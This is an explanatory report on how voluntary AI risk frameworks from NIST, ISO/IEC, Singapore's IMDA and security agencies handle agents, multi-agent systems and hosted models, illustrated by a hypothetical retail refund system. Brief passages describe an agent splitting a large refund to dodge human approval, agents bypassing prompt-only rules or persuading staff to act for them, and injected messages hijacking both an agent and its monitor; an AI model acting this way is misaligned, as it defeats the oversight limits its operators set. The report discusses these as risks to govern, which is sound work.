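# How voluntary AI risk management frameworks treat agents, multi-agent systems and hosted models

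## Voluntary risk frameworks and the kinds of deployment they cover

A voluntary AI risk framework is published guidance, not required by law, on how to find and manage the risks of AI systems. The best known comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is meant for organisations of every size and in every sector, and the OECD's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as non-binding.

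Other governments issue frameworks too. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote one specifically for AI agents, which are systems that take actions over several steps to reach a goal. International standards bodies publish standards for managing AI, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have written guidance on agents, and the companies that train the most capable models write safety frameworks for themselves. Apart from the companies' own frameworks, most of this guidance addresses both developers and deployers, which are organisations that put an AI system to use, whether they built it or bought it.

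The same language model can answer a shopper's questions in a chat window or look up the shopper's order and issue a refund. Some newer frameworks give separate advice for each of these deployment patterns.

### Types of framework

A general framework, such as NIST's 2023 framework, sets out a process for managing AI risk and leaves each organisation to work out the detail for its own systems. An organisation that follows NIST's framework has to decide who is responsible for AI risk, look for the risks, measure them and act on the results.

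A profile applies a general framework to one technology, sector or use. In *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples, and says a profile can also cover something many sectors share, such as large language models or cloud services. An organisation can write a current profile, which records how it manages AI risk today, and a target profile, which records the results it wants. It can then plan work to close the gaps between them. NIST prescribes no template, so profiles can vary widely in form and detail.

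Control overlays are more specific. A control is a single safeguard, such as restricting who may open a file or keeping a record of logins, and NIST maintains a large catalogue of them called SP 800-53. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, an overlay adds, changes or removes controls to suit a particular technology, sector or operating environment. It can also set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often an administrator must review user accounts. An organisation using the overlay has to put the listed controls in place.

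The main certifiable management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, whose requirements an outside auditor can check. It was published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO/IEC (2023) require an organisation to set up, maintain and continually improve an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to run its AI work. The British standards body BSI, in its summary *ISO/IEC 42001*, describes the result as "certifiable". Certification covers how the organisation manages AI, so a certified company could still run a badly designed agent.

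Finally, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks. In these, the developer names capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it commits to adding stronger safeguards. A threshold might concern how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack. These commitments cover the developer's own conduct, so a retailer that rents the model will find little in them about how to set up a refund agent.

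### Why organisations follow them

The pressure on a company to follow a voluntary framework comes mostly from the people it does business with, and sometimes from a law that mentions the framework. Ignoring the framework does not by itself lead to a fine.

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary in law, but contracts can give suppliers a strong commercial reason to seek certification. Version 12 of Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier of AI systems to the company to provide independent assurance. The supplier can pay for an assessment against the AI section of Microsoft's own requirements or submit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft's purchasing software checks a supplier's compliance status before a new engagement can go ahead.

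Customers and insurers may push in the same direction. AIUC, a San Francisco company that certifies and insures AI agents, has written a standard for them, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) described its purpose as giving businesses the kind of trust signals they already expect in cloud security and data privacy. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told the magazine that insurers "can often enforce that you do take certain steps" towards certification. Kvist has an interest in saying so, since the company sells both the certificate and the cover, but insurers do have reasons to look harder at AI. Insurance Business, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reported that many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI losses expressly, which leaves insurers exposed to claims they never priced. Some have begun adding explicit AI cover. Others can now use a standard form from January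 2026 to exclude certain injuries and damage arising from generative AI. (The form comes from the Insurance Services Office, which shares the abbreviation ISO with the standards body.)

There is less evidence on supervisors. NIST has drafted a profile that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks the profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care, but no regulator has to adopt it.

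The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) gives voluntary frameworks some legal weight. The law, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the offender cannot cure. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This clause is narrower than a general safe harbour, because the company must find the problem through its own review as well as follow the framework. The clause refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so a revision by NIST changes the test in Texas without a vote in the legislature.

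Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that they could demonstrate this by running a risk management programme consistent with the NIST framework. Governor Jared Polis signed a bill repealing and replacing the law on May 14, 2026. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law drops both the duty of reasonable care and the obligation to maintain a risk management programme. Companies that adopted the NIST framework mainly to comply with Colorado's law no longer have that reason to keep it.

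### The parts of an agent

A retailer's refund system can serve as a running example. It has three agents. The support agent talks with customers, reads their orders and proposes refunds. The fraud-check agent compares each proposal with the customer's history and clears or rejects it, and the payment agent sends the money. All three run on a language model that another company hosts. The system may pay refunds of up to $200 on its own, but an employee has to approve anything larger.

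There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges. IMDA's working description is of software that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. It breaks an agent built on a language model into parts, which the support agent illustrates:

| Part | What it does | In the support agent |
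|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets inputs and generates responses and decisions | The hosted language model |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in ordinary language | Offer refunds only within the returns policy |
| Memory | Holds information for the current task or for later ones | The customer's earlier complaints |
| Planning | Turns a task into a series of steps | Read the complaint, find the order, check the policy, propose a refund |
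| Tools | Let the agent read or change other systems | Access to the order database |
| Protocols | Give agents a standard way to communicate with tools and other agents | The format in which a proposal goes to the fraud-check agent |

The first three parts also appear in simpler applications such as chat assistants. Tools make the largest practical difference. An agent that can issue refunds can mistakenly send a customer $150 before anyone reads the conversation, whereas a chatbot without tools can only produce text that somebody would have to act on. Protocols are newer and still changing. Two in common use are the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent Protocol for communication between agents.

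IMDA adds two components for safety: logs of what the agent does, and controls such as access limits and human approval. The $200 limit is a control. The retailer could write it into the payment agent's instructions, or program the payment software to refuse any larger transfer that an employee hasn't approved. In a case study on an open-source agent platform, IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

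### Several agents, and a model on someone else's computers

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work to one another or otherwise affect each other's actions. IMDA describes three simple arrangements.

In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next one's input. The refund system works this way, with a proposal going from support to fraud check to payment. In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialised agents and calls on them as it would any other tool. The retailer could rebuild its system this way by adding a coordinating agent that receives the complaint, requests a fraud check if the case seems to need one, and then orders the payment. In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other as needed. The fraud-check agent might send a doubtful case back to the support agent with a question and continue with other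 cases in the meantime.

IMDA considers the sequential pattern suited to well-defined tasks and the swarm to open-ended ones, and real systems can mix them. The retailer can trace an error more easily in the sequential version, where every refund follows the same path, than in a swarm, where two similar complaints may pass through the agents in different orders.

The retailer has a security reason to divide the work among agents, because it can then give each one only the access it needs. Only the payment agent needs to move money, so the retailer can withhold that ability from the others, including the support agent, which reads messages from strangers.

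A hosted model service is a model or agent that runs on its supplier's computers and that customers reach over a network. The retailer could instead run a model on its own machines or rent complete refund agents from a vendor. Under Microsoft's definition of software as a service, the wider category, one supplier maintains common code for many customers and updates it automatically. A retailer using such a service may therefore find that its agents behave differently even though its own staff have changed nothing.

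### Why the category matters

The category an organisation chooses affects which risks it looks for. Suppose the retailer treats its system as three separate agents and tests each alone. The support agent follows the returns policy, the fraud-check agent catches most false claims and the payment agent sends the right sums, so all three pass. But the support agent might settle a $450 claim as three refunds of $150, and if the approval rule applies to each payment separately, no employee will see the claim. Testing the payment agent alone would not reveal this, because each payment is within its limit.

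IMDA lists several problems of this sort, including one close to the retailer's case, in which a support agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the refunds. An early mistake can also grow as later agents act on it, and customer data can reach an agent with weaker security. But IMDA cautions that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk rather than more of the familiar ones, so the case for a separate category rests partly on unfinished research.

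The category also affects which controls apply. NIST is preparing control overlays for AI, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how overlay writers can select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, modify them and set values for each type of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and security for developers. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's term for artificial intelligence since an executive order of September 29, 2026, and implies no greater ability.) The retailer's chatbot would belong with the assistants if it only answered questions, but it belongs with the agents once it can trigger a payment, even if the underlying model is the same.

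Categories can overlap. The refund system, for example, is both multi-agent and hosted. Some schemes handle this by applying the requirements for each category. A supplier that offers Microsoft an AI system as an online service needs both independent assurance for the AI and a security certificate for the service, normally under the separate standard ISO 27001.

The number of agents in the refund system depends on whose definition the retailer uses. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Their definition of an agent system allows for several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. Under that definition, the refund system could count as one agent system with three sub-agents, whereas it would fall under multi-agent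 systems in NIST's overlay project. A team that treats it as one system may be less inclined to examine what passes between the agents.

Responsibility also depends on the category. Microsoft distinguishes a "publisher", which develops, owns, manages or controls an AI system, from a "deployer", which integrates or operates one, including one that a third party developed. In the refund system, the retailer wrote the instructions, connected the tools and set the $200 limit, and it is responsible to the customer for the result. The company that hosts the model decides when to update it and may be the only party able to examine what an update changed. IMDA therefore treats using an outside party's agents as a risk factor, and advises organisations to consider how far it limits their visibility and control. A retailer that classes the refund system only as its own multi-agent project could easily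 overlook those limits, and learn only after a series of wrong payments that its contract gives it no right to ask the supplier what happened.

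## General frameworks of 2023 and 2024

A retailer planning the refund system in 2024 could have consulted NIST's January 2023 framework, the December 2023 management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024. The 2023 framework has no provisions written specifically for agents, though several apply to them. By 2024 researchers had begun to publish on agents, and some of their advice on approvals and shutdown was more specific than anything in NIST's framework.

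### The four functions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers the organisation's policies, who answers for AI risk, and an inventory of its AI systems. Under Map, the organisation describes a particular system and the setting it will work in, then decides whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing, both before release and regularly afterwards. Manage covers deciding which risks to treat first and what to do when something goes wrong.

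The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes a result, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented". The subcategories are not a checklist, and under NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web edition of this part of the framework, an organisation may choose only some of them.

NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic", so the same text applies to a hospital's scan reader and a bank's loan model. It has no separate provisions for chat assistants or any other deployment pattern. Organizations mostly supply the details of their own deployment under the framework's Map function.

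Under Map, the retailer would first write down what the refund system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what good or harm it might do (Map 1.1), and how much risk the company will accept (Map 1.5). Then it would categorise the system. Map 2.1 calls for defining the tasks the system will support and the methods it uses, and gives "classifiers, generative models, recommenders" as examples. Map 2.2 covers the limits of the system's knowledge and how people will use and oversee its output. Later subcategories cover costs and benefits, the scope of the application, components from other companies, and effects on people.

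NIST's examples in Map 2.1 are kinds of model. None of them tells a reader whether the system can act on its own answers.

### Provisions that apply to agents

NIST does not mention AI agents or models that use tools in the framework. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, since it covers machines that generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" with varying levels of autonomy, and an action such as paying a refund is a decision.

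NIST's framework refers to human oversight repeatedly. Under Govern 3.2, an organisation's policies should "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations", and Map 3.5 covers whether "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented". According to an appendix, these configurations can range "from fully autonomous to fully manual". A system might decide alone, pass the decision to an expert, or offer a second opinion. NIST says that some systems may need no oversight, such as a model that improves video compression, while others specifically require it, but it gives no test for distinguishing them. The retailer's $200 limit would satisfy Map 3.5 once somebody had assessed and documented it, as would a $2,000 limit.

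Under Manage 2.4, the organisation needs mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and staff who know they are responsible for using them. For a chatbot, this may mean taking down the chat window. The refund system is harder to stop cleanly, because at any moment some refunds will have passed the fraud check but not yet gone out. The provision also depends on what the retailer wrote under Map. If it recorded the intended use only as handling complaints, staff have no written standard for judging a run of odd payments.

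In the framework's executive summary, NIST lists a system's "interactions with other AI systems" among the sources of risk. None of the 72 subcategories addresses these interactions directly, but Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring a system and its components in use, which could include monitoring the messages between agents.

The other mention, in a passage on which risks to tackle first, could mislead the retailer. NIST suggests that systems "designed to interact only with computational systems" and trained on non-sensitive data may call for lower initial priority. The fraud-check and payment agents never talk to a customer, so a hasty reader might put them at the bottom of the list. But NIST adds that such systems can have downstream consequences, and that higher priority may suit any system whose output affects people, even indirectly, which would put the payment agent near the top.

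### Two assessments of one system

Suppose two of the retailer's employees apply the framework separately. The first treats the refund system as a single customer service system built on a generative model. The second follows the examples in Map 2.1 more literally and finds three systems: a support agent that proposes refunds and so counts as a recommender, a fraud-check agent that clears or rejects them and so counts as a classifier, and a payment agent that fits none of the examples.

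| Step in the framework | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and methods (Map 2.1) | One generative model that handles complaints | A recommender, a classifier and a payment step |
| Priority | High throughout, because the output affects customers | High for the support agent, lower for the two that deal only with software |
| Testing (Measure 2.3) | Whole complaints, from first message to payment | Each agent on its own task |
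| Oversight (Map 3.5) | An employee approves refunds above $200 | The same, plus a weekly check of the fraud-check agent's errors |
| Grounds for deactivation (Manage 2.4) | Refunds outside the returns policy | An error rate above a set level in any one agent |

The first assessor has a good chance of catching the support agent splitting a $450 claim into three payments of $150, because the tests follow each complaint to the end. The second assessor would probably miss this, but would notice sooner than the first if the fraud-check agent began clearing bad claims. Both have followed the framework, which does not determine how many systems the retailer has. NIST also leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

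The example is hypothetical, and two assessors might well agree after comparing their assessments. NIST also left this latitude deliberately, because a framework written for every sector can't specify much about any one of them. Companies that already understand agents can use the framework well, but it is less useful to those that have not realised they should record how many agents they have and what each can do.

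Profiles could have supplied the missing detail, but NIST did not include agents among the profile subjects it suggested in its roadmap for the framework. NIST is now revising the framework.

### ISO/IEC 42001

Any organisation that provides or uses AI-based products can apply ISO/IEC 42001, so both the retailer and the company hosting its model could hold a certificate. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, Davies describes the standard as a template that organisations can adopt. The retailer could bring its chatbot, sales forecasts and refund agents under one management system, and would need the same policies and routines even if it had no agents.

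The abstract of the ISO/IEC standard lists ethical considerations, transparency and continuous learning as examples of the challenges that AI poses. The examples do not include what a system has permission to do, which matters most for refunds. The standard can still apply to agents through its general approach to managing risk. A retailer has to manage the risk of overpayment, but, as with NIST's framework, only once someone has identified it.

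The 2023 edition is still current. Slovenia's standards body, SIST (2026), published it in May 2026 as the national version of a European standard.

### The Generative AI Profile

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024; AI 600-1) applies NIST's framework to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It adds suggested actions to the framework's functions, organised around twelve risks. The Texas law mentions this profile by name.

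The online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the risks. Seven mainly concern what a model produces:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, or false statements made with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- obscene or degrading content
- harmful bias
- information integrity, which includes disinformation
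- intellectual property

The other five are data privacy, environmental impacts, information security, human-AI configuration, and the value chain, which covers components from other companies.

No risk on the list is specifically about a system taking a wrong action, so the retailer would have to classify a bad refund by its cause. Confabulation fits if the support agent invented a purchase. Information security fits if a customer's message tricked the agent, and human-AI configuration fits if an employee approved a large refund without reading the case. None of the twelve risks fits well if each agent did its job correctly but together they refunded too much.

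The profile's suggested actions are more useful to the retailer than its list of risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces many of these actions, including several on shutdown. Under the shutdown actions, an organisation should set specific criteria for deactivating a system, review them regularly, and have a procedure for escalating incidents that meet them, whether for one context of use or for the whole system. The retailer could use this approach to suspend refunds and leave the chat running.

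Another action is to record the occasions when people "or other systems" override the model's decisions. That describes the fraud-check agent rejecting a proposed refund. But the action also recommends studying the overrides for links to content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from. Provenance is relevant to a suspicious image but has little to do with a disputed refund. This suggests the action was written more for generated content than for agents' actions.

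### Early papers on governing agents

NIST published its framework in January 2023. The next month, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argued that developers and regulators should anticipate the harms of systems that act with less and less human direction. They declined to define agents as a class. Instead they named four characteristics that raise a system's agency by degrees, especially in combination:

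- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time.

By this account, the retailer's $200 limit reduces the directness of impact for large refunds but leaves it high for small ones. Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human instruction or approval. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do only what their makers intended, inside the factory. Chan and colleagues call such robots autonomous but not agents.

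Chan and colleagues observed that neither the European Union's proposed AI Act, which sorted systems by their data and setting, nor the United Kingdom's plan to regulate AI sector by sector covered the development of agentic systems. They judged that frequent failures would be a weak deterrent to companies compared with the commercial incentives to build such systems. Their paper, presented in June 2023, already cited AutoGPT, a program that chained together calls to GPT-4 to carry out a task on a user's computer, and plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to Gmail.

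In December 2023 OpenAI published a paper with advice that a company could apply more directly. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree. It rises with the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, its ability to adapt, and its ability to work without supervision. They saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4. They proposed seven practices, which the refund system can illustrate:

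| Practice | In the refund system |
|---|---|
| Check that the system suits the task | Test complete refunds in realistic conditions, as well as single steps |
| Limit the action-space (the range of actions open to the agent) and require approval | An employee approves refunds above $200 |
| Set cautious defaults | The support agent asks a question when a claim is unclear |
| Make activity legible | Staff can read a record of what each agent did and why |
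| Monitor automatically | Another model checks the agents' actions |
| Make actions attributable | Each agent carries an identifier that leads back to the retailer |
| Keep the system interruptible | Staff can halt payments at any time |

The paper warns that rare errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. The paper therefore recommends testing the whole system in conditions close to real use. The first of the retailer's two assessors did something like this, and NIST's framework did not prevent the second from doing the same.

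They are also more specific than NIST about shutdown. A user should be able to withdraw one kind of access, such as financial credentials, or stop the agent altogether, and the order should also apply to any agents it has started. The agent should prepare a fallback in advance, which in the refund system might be a message telling customers with half-finished refunds that an employee will take over.

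Shavit and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these practices. A person who has to approve many actions quickly may stop reading them. An agent blocked from an action might persuade somebody else to take it, as the support agent could by asking an employee to issue a refund by hand. A malicious message that hijacks one model may also hijack the model monitoring it. Shavit and colleagues offered no method for securing agents against hijacking and expected that problem to need new practices. They called the seven practices an initial outline and listed open questions for each. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how responsibility is divided, since it sells models for other companies to build agents on.

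Both papers give reasons to look at particular features of a system, such as how directly it affects the world and how easily somebody can stop it. Neither supports a sharp boundary between agents and other systems. A framework could cover those features without creating a category for agents, but NIST's 2023 framework covers them only in general terms.

### Berkeley's profile of January 2025

The profile by Barrett and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, came a year after OpenAI's paper. It supplements NIST's framework and is mainly for developers of large general-purpose models. Barrett and colleagues want these developers to consider, before releasing a model, what later systems may foreseeably add to it, such as access to tools. The company hosting the retailer's model would therefore have to consider customers connecting it to a payment system.

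The retailer would find less relevant guidance. Version 1.1 shifted the profile's emphasis from complete AI systems towards the models inside them, and it says only some of the guidance is expected to be relevant to companies building on somebody else's model. A footnote says the emphasis may return to systems if developers start to build highly powerful ones by combining several smaller models. The version notes list agentic AI among the issues for future versions, and a separate Berkeley profile for agents followed.

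## Hosted models and agents supplied by another company

The retailer can test its hosted model's replies, but it can't examine the model itself or stop the host from replacing it unless its contract allows that. Frameworks differ in how they divide the work between the two companies, and few specify what a host must do for its customers when it changes a model.

### What the customer cannot see

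A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. A company that downloads the weights can keep a copy, confirm that the file hasn't changed, and repeat last month's tests on the same model. The retailer can't do this because it has no copy. If its support agent starts offering larger refunds, the cause could be a new version of the model, a change in the complaints or chance. Models often respond differently to identical input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), so a few odd refunds are weak evidence that the model has changed. According to Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, no standardised method exists for detecting this kind of drift in performance.

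The host may also run separate software that screens requests and replies for misuse. If the host tightens this screening, the agents can behave differently even though the model's weights are the same. For example, a kitchen knife retailer's agent might stop answering complaints about broken blades.

The two companies hold different records. The retailer can log what its agents send and receive, and every payment they make. The host knows which version of the model produced each reply and whether a filter was triggered, but it might not share either. Training data is usually hidden as well, but hosting is not the reason, since many companies that publish weights also keep their training data private.

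Rao and colleagues at NIST drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They recorded problems including poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents, and difficulty keeping logs across distributed infrastructure. They list who should do the monitoring as an open question. Their report collects what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often an unannounced update harms a customer.

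### NIST's provisions on third parties

NIST recognised part of this problem in its 2023 framework, writing that people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts. Three groups of provisions deal with outside suppliers.

Under Govern 6, an organisation should have policies for third-party risks, including infringement of intellectual property, and contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk". Under Map 4, it should map the technical and legal risks of each component of a system and document its own controls over them. Manage 3 covers regular monitoring of third-party resources and of the pre-trained models that a system is built on.

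The retailer could follow all of this without the host's help. It would list the hosted model as a component, record that its own staff cannot inspect it, and keep the $200 limit in payment software that the retailer controls. It would also plan for employees to handle refunds by hand if the host's service failed, though the contingency provision applies only if the retailer has judged the hosted model high-risk. The provisions give the retailer no rights against the host. If the retailer wants to know when the model changes, it needs a contract that requires the host to tell it.

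The Generative AI Profile of 2024 adds more specific actions (reproduced on the website myctrl.tools) to Manage 3. It recommends that an organisation apply its purchasing controls to third-party models, test for problems such as malware and poisoned training data, and review model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits. It also recommends reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or connecting it to a store of documents, which are changes that customers often make themselves. The retailer would do well to reassess the risks after the host changes the model too, though that action does not mention changes by the host.

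NIST has compared its AI Risk Management Framework with ISO/IEC 42001, and it matches both parts of Govern 6 to the standard's passages on suppliers and on allocating responsibilities. A retailer certified to the standard should therefore have considered how responsibilities are divided between it and its suppliers.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, builds on the way cloud companies and their customers already divide security work. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls that distinguishes the roles of suppliers from the role of the customer. The retailer would have to read it both as a customer of the host and as the supplier of a refund service to its shoppers.

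### What the host can do, and NIST's draft on misuse

A company that hosts a model keeps control of it after release, while one that publishes the model's weights gives up most of that control. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, covers this difference in some detail. It offers voluntary guidelines for preventing people from deliberately using powerful models to cause serious harm, for example by building weapons or attacking computer networks.

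| Task | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about misuse | The host can scan requests and have people check suspicious ones | The publisher depends largely on reports from others |
| Stop a user | The host can block requests or restrict the account | The publisher cannot recall a copy |
| Fix a flaw | The host can update the model for all its customers | Each user has to install the new version |
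| Return to an older version | The host decides whether to offer it | Anyone who kept a copy can go back |

The institute suggests that a developer could first offer a model over a network to learn its effects, and publish the weights later. It warns that the options for rolling a model back are "severely limited" once its weights are widely available.

The host's control both helps the retailer and exposes it to risk. If researchers find a phrase that makes the support agent ignore its instructions, the host can patch the model overnight without any work by the retailer's staff. With downloaded weights, the retailer could go on running the flawed version for years. But a bad update from the host would arrive as quickly as a patch, and if the host's misuse filter wrongly suspended the retailer's account, all three agents would stop at once.

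Most of the institute's recommendations are for the company that first develops a model, because that company knows the most about the design and decides how to release it. The institute also says that companies supplying computing power should help protect the weights from theft. "Model hosting platforms" should set terms of service and watch for misuse, though the phrase here means sites that distribute models, a narrower sense of hosting than the one used above. Deployers should start from the information the developer shares and then manage the risks of their own application. To make that possible, the developer should publish the steps deployers ought to take and update its reports regularly, for instance with each major version.

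That last recommendation would help the retailer, but the rest of the draft has little bearing on refunds. It covers threats to public safety and national security and excludes accidental harms, such as a model update that made the support agent grant refunds too readily.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to address multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next, and to include a way of reporting incidents. The second draft of the guidelines, from January 2025, has a practice on reporting misuse but none specifically on multi-agent systems. The public could comment on that draft until March 15, 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A March 2026 update to Werner's article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks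 of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still called the guidelines a draft.

### Platform providers and system providers in Singapore's framework

A supplier of AI agents may depend on several other suppliers. In version 1.5 of its framework for agents, published in May 2026, IMDA distinguishes platform providers from system providers (also called app developers). It places both in a chain with model developers, tool suppliers, deployers and end users.

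Under IMDA's scheme, if the retailer built its agents with another company's agent-building service, that company would be the platform provider. A vendor that sold the retailer a finished refund agent would be a system provider. In the running example the retailer wrote the agents itself, so it is both system provider and deployer. The division of roles matters when something goes wrong, because a platform provider may have detailed records of what the agents did but know nothing about the returns policy they were supposed to follow.

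IMDA holds the organisation that deploys an agent, and the people who oversee it, accountable for the agent's actions. It advises deployers to set out in contracts who is responsible for what, with attention to security, performance guarantees and data protection. It also advises them to ask suppliers what an agent can do and how it handles data, and to look for technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of every tool it calls. If a supplier can't offer these, the deployer can build its own system or narrow the task, for example by keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

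IMDA treats outside suppliers as a factor in how likely a failure is. The damage a failure would do depends on other factors, such as whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. This seems right for refunds. A wrong refund of $150 costs the retailer the same whoever runs the model, but the retailer may take longer to notice repeated errors if it can't see what changed.

Two companies in IMDA's case studies show what deployers can do on their own. The drug company MSD restricts agents built into outside software to that software by default. For example, an agent supplied with a sales program could not act on MSD's other systems without approval. MSD reasons that each vendor tests its agents within its own product, but actions that cross from one product to another may not have had the same testing. PwC Singapore has an internal team that watches for changes to the models behind its report-drafting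 agents. The team handles updates through the firm's normal procedure for software changes, so individual users don't have to deal with them. Neither case study includes figures on how many failures these measures prevented.

### Advice for buyers from six security agencies

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), divides its advice among developers, vendors and operators. The agencies expect buyers to use the sections for developers too, as a guide to what to look for in a product.

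The agencies' main advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They suggest first considering whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping a low-value process altogether. A buyer that goes ahead should:

- check that outside components come from trusted sources and are up to date, and keep a register of them
- limit agents to approved tools, in approved versions
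- consult CISA's guidance on software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a product
- begin with little access and autonomy, and extend them as experience allows
- decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and who answers for errors

One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the retailer's situation. An organisation with an agent that sorts support requests and looks up customers' accounts adds a scheduling component from another company. It doesn't properly review what the component can reach, and the system checks permissions only when it starts up. An attacker takes over the component, uses the old permissions to get into account management, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking permission at every request and keeping agents with different functions apart. The retailer could do both whether or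 not its model was hosted.

Whether the retailer should run the refund system at all under this guidance is less clear. On a strict reading, the task is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive, because the support agent reads customers' records and the payment agent moves money. On a more lenient reading, small refunds could be acceptable, because the agencies advise classifying each action by its likely impact and how easily it can be reversed. The agencies set no threshold. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice about low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

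Some of the recommendations are hard to follow with a hosted model. One is that operators should monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, but a customer can monitor only what the host reveals. An appendix recommends using only components that the owner "fully understands". Taken literally, this would rule out every large language model, because even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it reaches its answers. A buyer can still use the monitoring advice to assess a product before signing, by asking for the records that monitoring would require. The agencies say little about contracts.

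### Whether hosting is a separate category

The list "single agent, multi-agent system, hosted service" mixes two kinds of description. The first two terms describe how the software is arranged, and the third describes who runs it. If the retailer moved the model to its own machines, it would still have three agents passing work to one another. A chat assistant or a model that only forecasts sales can also be hosted.

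Most of the frameworks are consistent with treating hosting as a property any deployment can have. IMDA lists operation by an outside party as one of several risk factors. None of the five use cases in NIST's overlay project is specific to hosted services. NIST's 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile names cloud-based services and acquisition as subjects for cross-sector profiles.

Hosting also varies in how much control it leaves the retailer. The retailer could rent computers from a cloud company and run a downloaded model on them, in which case it would choose the version and decide when to change it. At the other extreme, it could rent finished agents from a vendor that itself rents a model from a host, and have no direct dealings with the company that makes the updates. A form with a single box marked "hosted" would not distinguish between these cases.

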